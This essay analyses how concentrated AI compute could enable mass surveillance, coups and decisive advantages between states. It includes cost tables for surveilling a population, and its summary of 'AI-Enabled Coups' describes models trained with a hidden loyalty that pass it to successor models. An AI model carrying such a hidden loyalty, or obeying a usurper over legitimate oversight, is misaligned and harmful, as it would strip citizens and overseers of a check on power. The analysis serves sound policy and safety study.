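In the past, a surveillance state needed a huge staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of 16 million. At that ratio, a country of 100 million would need more than 550,000. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that manpower was the bottleneck in mass surveillance and that AI removes it. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the computer scientist David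 Bader similarly says that profiling millions of Americans used to be "computationally impractical".

Speech and video take far more computation than text. The last column of the table compares each cost with the cost of renting all 195,000 chips in the opening case for a year, about $4.5 billion at $2.64 per chip per hour.

| Material, for 100 million people | Price | Cost per year | Compared with the pool |
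|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens of text a day, cheap model | $0.10 per million tokens | $73 million | 1.6% |
| The same text, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 per million tokens | $5.8 billion | 130% |
| 30 minutes of phone calls a day, transcribed | $0.0045 per minute | $4.9 billion | 110% |
| 30 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds | $0.10 per million tokens | $9.5 billion | 210% |

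The last row adapts a calculation by Patel, who put the cost of processing footage from 100 million cameras across the United States at about $30 billion a year, with 1,000 tokens per frame. That number of cameras is plausible, since the country had about 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018, according to a court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*. A country with under a third as many people might have 30 million cameras.

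A government could spend much less than the table suggests by skipping frames in which nothing moves, matching faces with a far smaller program, and transcribing calls with open-weight software on its own chips. Even so, a large inference budget makes much more difference to how many calls and cameras a state can follow than to how many messages it can read.

### False alarms and second checks

Reading everything is easier than drawing the right conclusions from it. Suppose a government is looking for terrorists in a country of 100 million people, where one person in 100,000 is a terrorist. If its model flags all 1,000 terrorists but also 1% of everyone else, the list will include about a million innocent people, and only about one in a thousand people on it will be a terrorist.

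A better model could then check the people on the list. If GPT-6.2 Astra read 200,000 tokens of each person's material and wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the check would cost $2 per person at Willison's prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. In a third check, the model might read 2 million tokens per person in portions and write 100,000, for $20. In the table, each extra check is assumed to leave 90% of the real targets and 1% of the innocent people on the list.

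| Stage | People checked | Cost | Real targets left | Innocent people left | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 100 million | $73 million | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Second check | 1,001,000 | $2 million | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Third check | 10,900 | $0.2 million | 810 | 100 | 89% |

The extra checks add only 3% to the bill because the expensive model checks so few people. If the government makes a new list every day, they cost more, about $800 million a year, but still less than a fifth of the cost of the pool. But if the first reading flagged a new random 1% of people each day, 97% of the population would be on the list at least once a year.

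The table is too optimistic because it assumes that each check's errors are independent of the others. A novelist who is researching bombs may look guilty however carefully a model reads the same messages. If that is true of one in a thousand of the wrongly flagged people, about 1,100 innocent people will still be flagged after the last check, more than the 810 real targets. Extra computation won't clear them because there is no automatic way to verify what someone intends, so the police need other evidence, such as an interview or a search.

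A model trained on police files could go wrong by learning whom the police already suspected. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many predictions about AI, describe a similar failure in medicine in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

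Finding a known person is much easier than predicting what someone will do. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned around three million faces with live facial recognition cameras and reported ten false alerts. At that rate, scanning 100 million faces would produce a little over 300 false alerts.

A government looking for critics has an easier job than one looking for terrorists, because critics are far more common and it can find criticism in the text of their messages without having to infer a hidden plan. If 1% of people criticise the government in their messages, the first reading finds a million critics and wrongly flags 990,000 other people. After a second check, 99% of the people still flagged are critics. The government may not mind the remaining errors, since people who fear being flagged are more careful about what they write.

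### Data and legal access

Since the reading costs so little, a government's main difficulty is getting the text. Much of it is on the servers of phone companies, banks and email providers. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects some of the data that people have handed to such companies, though Patel says it protects none. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location records. But an agency can often buy similar data from commercial brokers without one.

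Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes that few laws limit what the US government can do with AI, so some very unpopular uses may be legal. Contracts add some limits. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by someone at OpenAI, says that the company's agreement with the Pentagon bars using its models for domestic mass surveillance, including surveillance that uses commercially available data.

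A supplier's refusal gives people limited protection, however. A company can keep its best model out of a surveillance programme, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon, but a government doesn't need the best model to read people's messages. It could download an open-weight model that does the job well enough, and it would have no contract with the developer limiting how it used the model.

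Encryption is a bigger obstacle. Apps such as Signal scramble messages so that only the sender's and receiver's devices can read them, which leaves the company with no readable copy to hand over. A government then has to either force the app maker to change its software or break into the phones itself. Breaking in needs depth, and a large pool of compute could run thousands of searches for flaws at once. A single flaw might open millions of phones until the manufacturer fixed it, and the government could use the data from those phones for surveillance that needs only breadth.

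### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Governments already use AI to watch people, though the programmes that outsiders know about are much narrower than reading everything a population writes.

In March 2025 senior US State Department officials said the department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. Students it identified could lose their visas. The next month US Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the software company Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking their cases. Both programmes combine data about foreign nationals, over whom the government has unusually strong legal powers.

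The largest known collection of speech is Israel's. The Guardian and its partners reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, had stored recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and cut off some of the unit's services in September. A company that rents computers to a state can therefore interrupt such a programme, but the agency can move its data elsewhere.

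OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. The accounts' users had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for tools to monitor social media. OpenAI could see the requests, but not whether anyone built the tools.

In 2026 the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic drew attention to American surveillance programmes. Experts quoted in TechRadar's *Mass surveillance isn’t just viable, it already happens* believed that mass surveillance with AI was already happening. The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning any such surveillance.

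### Why rulers need other people

A government that knows who its opponents are still needs people to make arrests, guard prisons and run the tax system. A ruler who gives an illegal order depends on those people to carry it out. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces officers balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

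People inside a government can also expose what it is doing. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* gives the example of Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed the scale of the National Security Agency's surveillance in 2013. If AI agents had done the work of Snowden and his colleagues, fewer people would have known about it, and perhaps none of them would have told the press.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, that AI could remove this check on rulers. They are writing about future systems that are better than people at most of the relevant work. Their argument has four main steps:

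1. Seizing power illegally has always required many people's cooperation, and any of them might refuse, resist or warn others.
2. Advanced AI will be able to do many of those people's jobs.
3. A workforce of people has divided loyalties, but someone who controls AI systems could make all of them obey one person.
4. A leader could therefore replace the people who might refuse, then take power or keep it without them.

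Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only the leader. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later buys, and those models might pass it on when they help build their successors. Or a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to the best AI and use it for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning.

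### Which steps need concentrated compute

Unlike reading everyone's messages, replacing officials with AI could use up a very large pool of inference. Suppose an agent needs to read 10 million tokens and write 200,000 each working day to do one official's job. With GPT-6.2 Sol, which Willison lists at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, that costs $22 a day, or $5,500 a year. A million such agents would cost $5.5 billion a year, somewhat more than the entire pool in the opening case. With the best models, they would cost $22 billion. The token counts are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

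| Part of the plan | What it mainly needs | How much a large inference budget helps |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing officials | Agents able to do perhaps a million jobs | A great deal |
| Replacing soldiers and police | Robots, drones and factories | Somewhat |
| Hiding a loyalty in models that others use | Access to the training process | Very little |
| Exclusive access to better AI | A secret model, or far more inference than anyone else | A great deal, mainly for hacking and planning |

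A plotter who hides a loyalty in a model the army uses needs very little compute of their own, because the army pays to run the model. The plot still depends indirectly on concentration, because if many agencies and companies rely on models from a handful of developers, one compromised training run can affect all of them.

Even a short lead in AI could be enough for a coup if its leaders had exclusive access to the best models. In October 2026, open-weight models were about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking. That lead is modest in a long contest between states, but a coup takes only days or weeks. Afterwards its leaders would control the police, the courts and the broadcasters, and they could keep that control after everyone else had equally good AI.

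The third step, about loyalty, is the least certain today. Current models sometimes refuse instructions, and developers can't fully control how they behave, so an AI workforce might refuse a ruler's order or carry it out badly. But developers are working hard to make models follow instructions more reliably, which would also make the models more useful to a usurper unless developers build in firm limits.

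### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt it much more slowly than developers improve it. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods instead of modern AI. Factories similarly took about 40 years to benefit much from electric power, since they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Much of what an organisation knows is also not written down, so an AI agent can't take over just by reading the files.

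The slow adoption of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a strong reason to doubt that a ruler could replace a million officials in a year. A tax office that ran on unreliable agents would soon collect less tax. But much of that slowness comes from safety rules, such as those for medical devices, and a government can exempt itself from its own rules. A ruler who only wants obedience may also accept many more mistakes than a hospital would. Instead of reforming every ministry, a ruler could build one new security agency around AI and use it to control the rest of the government.

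Their claim about speed is also narrower than people sometimes assume. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that the slow spread of AI supports their prediction about jobs, while their view of misuse rests on a separate argument about how well a society can defend itself. So slow adoption is a reason to doubt that AI will quickly replace the civil service, but it doesn't rule out more surveillance, which takes far less reorganisation.

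Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance, authoritarianism and concentrated power among the risks that deserve more attention if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, because people will use it to pursue their own interests. They disagree with Davidson and colleagues mostly about whether to expect a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of freedom.

### Machines, guards and technicians

A government can use a model to choose whom to arrest, but it needs police to make the arrests. To replace its police and soldiers, it would have to build large numbers of robots or drones, then arm, charge and repair them. Drones can kill people and watch streets, but they are poor at searching houses or holding prisoners. Until robots can do such work, a ruler still needs many people who are willing to use force.

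But a government might need fewer people to enforce its orders than before. A ruler only has to replace the soldiers who would refuse orders, and good information lets a small loyal force do more. If 2,000 loyal officers know where the organisers of a protest will be the next morning, they may be able to stop it before the rest of the police have to choose a side. Cheap surveillance can weaken the check that Davidson and colleagues describe long before AI can replace a soldier.

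The pool also depends on people. Its 195,000 chips need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and technicians could shut them down or give outsiders access. If the government moved most of its administration onto a few data centres, a small group of engineers could shut down that administration. With concentrated compute, a ruler therefore needs the cooperation of fewer people but depends more on each of them. A ruler would presumably choose those engineers carefully and watch them closely.

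### What citizens can do with AI

Citizens can use the same models to watch the government. A million pages of public contracts, budgets and court records contain about 700 million tokens, which a cheap model can read for around $70. A local newspaper could afford that every week. Watching a government takes much less reading than watching a population of 100 million, because the government produces fewer documents. But the most important documents may be secret, and journalists can't demand them as the police can demand a phone company's records.

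AI could also help people defend themselves legally. If the government wrongly flagged a million people, a $2 run could draft an appeal for each of them, for a total of $2 million. Sharp and colleagues expect that widely available agents could help people claim benefits and deal with officials, though they warn that richer people may get better results from better agents. Appeals are useful only if independent judges read them and officials obey the rulings. A million appeals could also overwhelm the courts unless judges had help too.

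Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents could help people organise by drafting policy proposals, running campaigns and making it easier to reach agreements. That would ease the problem of asking millions of people for 12 cents' worth of compute each. A government can also use agents for politics, for example to flood a public consultation with invented opinions. Writing a personal 500-token message to each of 100 million people with a cheap model costs about $25,000, which an opposition party could pay as easily as the state. The state would have an advantage if it knew more about each reader or controlled the channels that carry the messages.

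Citizens who organise with AI also leave records. If their agents run in data centres that the government controls, the government can read their plans as they make them. They would be safer running open-weight models on their own machines. Seven H100s can run a 500-gigabyte model, so a union or a large church could own them, but a group of neighbours probably couldn't.

Defence works best where one person's effort protects everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor note that defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and that Google has built language models into tools that test open-source software. A phone maker that fixes a flaw protects everyone who installs the update, and the largest phone makers can pay for far more inference than any group of citizens. But they can help only while the law lets them, and a government could forbid a fix or require a backdoor.

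### Whether equal shares would protect people

Suppose every person in a country of 100 million has an equal share of compute, and the state can use only the shares of one million loyal officials. At 2026 rents, a share is worth about $45 a year, so the officials' shares are worth $45 million a year. That would cover 62% of the cost of reading everyone's text with a cheap model, or all of it at the half price OpenAI charges for work that can wait. Equal compute therefore wouldn't stop the state from reading people's messages. Unlike its citizens, the state could also legally demand the data and send police to act on the results.

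Equal shares would protect people better against uses that need more compute. Transcribing half an hour of calls per person per day would take over a hundred times the compute in the officials' shares. Those shares could run about 8,000 AI officials, far fewer than a million, so the government would still depend on people who could refuse its orders. It could also run far fewer searches for flaws in phones than with the whole pool.

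Citizens would have to combine their shares to get much use from them. One person's share could run an agent like the AI officials for only two days a year. A thousand people together could keep eight such agents working full time, enough for a small legal aid office or a newsroom. The state's officials already work in an organisation with a budget and a chain of command, so they could combine theirs much more easily.

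The equality might not last, either. If the state taxed compute at 30%, an ordinary rate for other taxes, it would have 58,500 chips, enough to run almost 250,000 AI officials. It could also order the operators of the shared data centres to give it the rest. The shares would then protect people only if enough operators, judges and police officers refused to cooperate, so limits on concentrated compute would have to be in place before AI could do those people's jobs.

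## When a compute lead decides a contest between states

Unlike a government's own citizens, a rival state has an army and may also have nuclear weapons and plenty of chips. In a contest with a rival, the value of a government's compute depends on how much the rival has, and a small lead can matter far more than it does in ordinary work. For example, a government that wants to read a rival's secret messages needs codebreakers who are ahead of the rival's codemakers, and it may learn nothing if they are slightly behind. A better battery, by contrast, is useful even if other countries have equally good ones.

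### What a threefold lead is worth

Economists often model contests with a simple formula. If one side has strength x and the other has strength y, the first side wins with probability:

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures how much the contest favours the stronger side. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. A side three times as strong as its opponent wins about 63% of the time if m is 0.5, 75% if m is 1 and 96% if m is 3. When m is very high, even a side with a tiny lead usually wins. A side that is only 10% stronger wins 52% of the time if m is 1, but 95% if m is 30.

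However, three times the compute may give much less than three times the strength. The table shows how likely a side with 3 million chips is to beat a side with 1 million, under three assumptions about how strength grows with compute.

| m | Strength grows in proportion to compute | Strength grows like task length in AISI's hacking tests | Strength grows with the logarithm of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
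| 0.5 | 63% | 59% | 51% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 52% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% | 56% |

The AISI column assumes that three times the compute allows tasks about twice as long. The last column uses the logarithms of the two chip counts, 6.48 and 6, as the strengths, so the threefold lead almost disappears.

Some evidence supports a logarithm. Fogelson and colleagues cite research that combined many test scores into one index of ability and found that it rose roughly with the logarithm of training compute. But strength can grow much faster than the index that measures it, as in chess. A world champion's rating of 2,800 is less than twice a club player's 1,500, but the champion would win almost every game, because each additional 400 points multiplies a player's strength in the formula by ten (with m = 1). If the index of AI ability works like a chess rating, the last column is much too low.

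Nobody has measured m for contests between states that use AI or knows which column is closest to the truth, so any claim that a threefold lead in compute would or wouldn't be decisive relies on guesses about both.

### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

The contest formula depends only on the ratio of the two sides' compute, so giving both of them ten times as much doesn't change the predicted outcome. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that real contests often change as both sides invest more, which tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

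One of their models concerns software flaws. An attacker wants flaws that the defender doesn't know about, since the defender can repair the others. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, both at random, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table applies the formula to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker makes three times the effort |
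|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 27 |
| 25 | 19 | 56 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker can use nearly all of its discoveries. This makes a threefold compute lead very valuable. Once the defender has found 90 of 100 flaws, the same lead adds only one usable flaw.

Invasions follow a similar pattern. A defender with few troops leaves gaps where an attacker can concentrate its forces. In 1940, Germany went around France's Maginot Line fortifications, which didn't extend along the Belgian border. A defender with enough troops to hold the whole border leaves no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe think large swarms of defensive drones might eventually protect a target in the same way, though they are far from certain.

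The software model favors the defender by assuming that nobody adds new flaws and that every flaw the defender finds is fixed, but programmers write new code every day and many owners are slow to install repairs. The model also favors the attacker by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Two governments that run the same AI model would probably find many of the same flaws.

### Where computation is the bottleneck

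A compute lead matters most where a shortage of compute is limiting the work. Finding software flaws is one example, because a program can quickly test whether an attack works. Repairing them is slower. An agent may write a repair in minutes, but the owner of a power station has to test it and wait for a safe time to restart the equipment. An attacker can use the flaw in the meantime, however much compute the defender has.

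Weapons research also depends on testing and manufacture. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. A government that designed a new weapon in a week would still need years to build it, but a rival would also need years to build a defence. The paper warns that if AI greatly sped up science, a country might be unable to update its defences fast enough.

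Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects manufacturing to be less of an obstacle. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, even without better robots, because so much of the cost is engineering and paperwork. His evidence includes the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%.

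Those figures support a smaller saving. If AI did all of that work for free, 31% to 51% of the companies' costs would remain, so total costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to drop by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale expects some of this to happen, since expensive parts often contain cheap materials. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

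Computation is a bottleneck in intelligence analysis. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States collects more data than its analysts can process. A government with a large inference budget could work through the backlog without launching new satellites, so rivals might not notice. But analysis can't reveal what the sensors missed, and a rival can plant false evidence for them to detect.

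How much a compute lead helps a country's economy depends on how much work AI can do. Zvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if AI could do most jobs, the amount of inference a country could run would determine its economic power much as labour does today. The country would still need mines, factories and power lines, which take time to build. The United States receives 72% of the world's new AI compute but produces only about a quarter of world output, so its economic lead is still much smaller than its compute lead.

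### Whether a short lead could be decisive

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a small lead could be decisive if AI improved fast enough. If a system could go from human ability to far beyond it within days, a project only a few months ahead could complete that transition before the next project began it. Many people instead expect gradual progress in many places at once, so that no project gets far ahead of the rest.

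Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that gradual progress doesn't rule out a decisive lead. His argument has three steps:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 30 years over everyone else would have been enough to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860 because of steamships with iron hulls.
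2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between three years and about four months would have the same effect.
3. Technology projects often have leads of this size. A project could keep its lead by hiding its own discoveries while using everyone else's.

Kokotajlo put the chance that some AI project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more, even if progress is gradual. He argued that the project would only have to know more than any other project, which it could do by adding its secret discoveries to the public ones. It would not have to make discoveries faster than the rest of the world combined, as a common objection assumes.

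Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the third step was mistaken because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the leader is three years ahead when projects make 100 discoveries a year, so it has 300 discoveries that its rivals lack. If the pace rises to 1,000 a year and the leader is still 300 ahead, its rivals can catch up in less than four months. The original argument requires a three-year lead, so the leader would now have to hide 3,000 discoveries, which is hard if most of its progress comes from public research.

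Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible if one company does a large share of the important research, perhaps 30%. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who forecast gradual progress but also accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Christiano doubted that smaller actors such as companies could do this. The argument is therefore stronger for a government with a large pool of compute than for the AI projects Kokotajlo first had in mind.

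Its first step is harder to apply today, because the examples come mostly from before nuclear weapons. A modern army could have defeated any army of 1910, but a country 30 years behind today may still be able to destroy its enemy's cities. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it give way on the issues it cares about most. Even without nuclear weapons, an opponent may refuse to submit. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

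### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive lead without fighting. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what would happen if AI and robots could do nearly all work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce still more output, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. He illustrates this with a formula in which Y₀ is a country's starting output, k is a constant and t is time:

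Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, trading as a single bloc, has the other 40%. The country's share rises to 86% by the time its economy has grown tenfold, and to 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. With the ordinary growth of recent decades, in which large and small economies can grow at the same rate, its share would stay at 60%.

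Davidson examines several objections:

- **Trade.** If other countries trade with one another, they grow as one large economy. The leader must therefore start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but Davidson thinks it could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain.
- **Self-sufficiency.** No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips require machines and materials from many places. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half would still be ahead and might accept the temporary loss.
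- **Copying.** Other countries can copy technology much faster than the leader can invent it. Davidson finds this objection the most convincing.

Copying would be hard to prevent because the leader's AI would be most profitable in other countries' factories. Workers in Germany might use an American model to learn how to build better robots, but those robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making some very profitable sales. Davidson thinks a decisive economic lead would require a large, coordinated effort of this kind, perhaps by an alliance against authoritarian states or by a small group that had seized power.

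Physical construction also takes time. Davidson calculates that a company with $1 trillion of factories and equipment would need about nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. He had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AI matched human abilities, so overtaking would take about nine years, long enough for rivals to build or steal similar AI. He now considers faster doubling more plausible, because by then AI might be much better than people at inventing new technology.

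Davidson's analysis deliberately leaves out war. A nuclear-armed country that expected to become powerless might threaten to use its weapons before the leading country got too far ahead.

### What a disarming nuclear strike would require

A compute lead is hardest to make decisive against a state with nuclear weapons, which can deter an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive for it to strike back. To overcome all opposition, a government would have to destroy those weapons, stop the orders to launch them, or shoot down the missiles in flight, and do so for every nuclear rival.

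Missile submarines are the hardest targets. They can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, only low-pitched sound travels far through it, and submarines are now so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that better algorithms can't fully make up for weak signals. A system that flags every faint sound will also flag whales, ships and decoys, and a less sensitive one will miss submarines.

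Stefanick also expects new technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them. Russia and China keep theirs in waters close to home, where they can install sensors and mines and send aircraft much more easily than a distant enemy can. He concludes that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least another 20 years. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection. The improvement is gradual, and Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

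Pimpale is much less confident that submarines will stay hidden. A moving submarine can sometimes leave a surface wake that satellite radar can detect, and certain lasers can reach submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. If AI made satellites and underwater drones cheap, a government could use satellites to search the oceans and drones to follow any submarines they found. But cheaper satellites help only if there is a signal to detect, and Sanchez's review didn't find that space-based sensors offered a real improvement. The specialists' case is stronger when it comes to foreseeable technology, but they can't rule out that AI will invent a better sensor.

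Mobile missiles are easier to find. Russia and China carry some of theirs on large trucks, and a model could learn to recognise the trucks in satellite images. They can cheaply hide the missiles by putting nets over roads, building decoys or moving at night. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* concludes that simple changes in how a country operates its mobile missiles are enough to protect them today, and that newer countermeasures could keep them safe in the near future. A country doesn't need AI as good as its enemy's to use these methods.

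A large inference budget might help most with disabling the enemy's command system, because that could involve finding flaws in software. But nuclear states have built many backups, so a cyberattack might delay retaliation without preventing it. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter that tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

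### Missile defence

An attacker could afford to miss a few missiles if it could shoot them down. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model in which A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor has a probability P of hitting its missile, and each missile that gets through has a probability Q of destroying its target. The expected number of successful missiles is:

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is 50%, Q is 100%, and there are two interceptors for each missile. If 100 missiles are launched, 25 get through. If both sides have ten times as many weapons, 250 get through. Growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker, unlike in the software model. A defender probably can't deploy enough interceptors to block every path.

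Suppose an attacker fires 1,000 missiles. The defender would need ten interceptors per missile to reduce the expected number that get through to about one. In an illustration by Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender would have to spend $100 billion to stop $1 billion worth of missiles. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, each side would spend $1 billion. But if every missile released ten decoys that the defender couldn't tell from warheads, the defender would need 110,000 interceptors, which would cost $11 billion even at the lower price.

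The Trump administration is planning space-based interceptors for its Golden Dome missile defence system. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) estimates that such a system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would also have to keep replacing interceptors as they fell out of orbit. Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. They could also avoid missile defences altogether, for example with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

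### How certain an attacker would have to be

A strike that destroys nearly all of a rival's weapons can still end in disaster, because a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose the rival has ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker destroys all of them only about 33% of the time. Raising the chance for each to 99.9% increases that to about 90%.

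*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attack, the prize must be worth at least:

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth about 1,002 when the chance of success is 50%, 112 when it is 90%, and 11 when it is 99%. An AI that made success much more likely could therefore make a first strike more tempting, even though the strike would still be risky.

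But the attacker could not reliably know π, because nobody can rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine at once. Testing malicious software on the real command network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, similarly concludes that a large technological lead might make a successful first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

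Specialists disagree about whether a partial success would be worth anything. Many academics think that if 10% of Russia's or China's weapons survived, the damage would be so great that destroying the other 90% would hardly matter. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and have aimed to limit the damage. A lead in AI would give a government more leverage under the second view.

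A sudden breakthrough could also leave a rival vulnerable for a short time. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters, though it could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal. Winter-Levy says the main question is whether AI improves faster than other countries can adapt. Even if it does, armed forces would need time to test a new system and learn to use it.

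Fear of a first strike could cause a war even before such a strike became possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI made it easier to find and destroy nuclear weapons, every nuclear power would have to assume its own were less safe. It might respond by building more of them, letting junior officers launch them, or preparing to fire at the first warning. Any of these would make an accidental war more likely.

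### Theft and alliances

Rivals can act before a leader pulls ahead, and their cheapest option is usually to steal its ideas. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but spies and businessmen smuggled out the designs.

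Theft is less effective against a lead in compute, because a stolen model comes without the chips to run it on. A thief gains most from stealing results, such as the design of a weapon or a list of software flaws, because the leader has already done the computation behind them.

Rivals can also pool their resources. In the contest formula with m = 1, a leader three times as strong as each rival beats one rival 75% of the time, two combined 60% of the time, and three combined 50% of the time. Pooling is harder in practice, because allies have to share secrets and agree on what to do with the results. Kokotajlo expects cooperation to be harder in AI research than in trade, since research depends on a small number of talented people talking to one another.

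An alliance against the United States would also have less compute today, because the American share is larger than everyone else's combined. But other countries make many of the parts and machines that American chips depend on. These countries could slow the growth of the American lead by refusing to supply them, even if they owned few chips themselves.

### Threats against data centres

A weaker state could instead threaten the hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tried, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A rival might start with spying and secret sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

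Hendrycks and colleagues compare the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects with nuclear deterrence, which the superpowers had to maintain deliberately, for example by limiting missile defences in a 1972 treaty. AI powers would have to make clear which actions would provoke which response, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a larger war. They also recommend letting rivals observe one another's projects and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

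Very large data centres such as Colossus 2 are tempting targets because their owners can't hide or move them. Some future sites will be harder to protect because they will be abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly draw the attention of adversaries who want to hurt a rival.

Bombing a data centre would harm training more than inference, because a government can spread inference over thousands of smaller sites. Destroying chips also doesn't destroy a finished model if its owner has copies elsewhere. Pimpale therefore thinks sabotage would have to come before the leader had trained a sufficiently capable AI.

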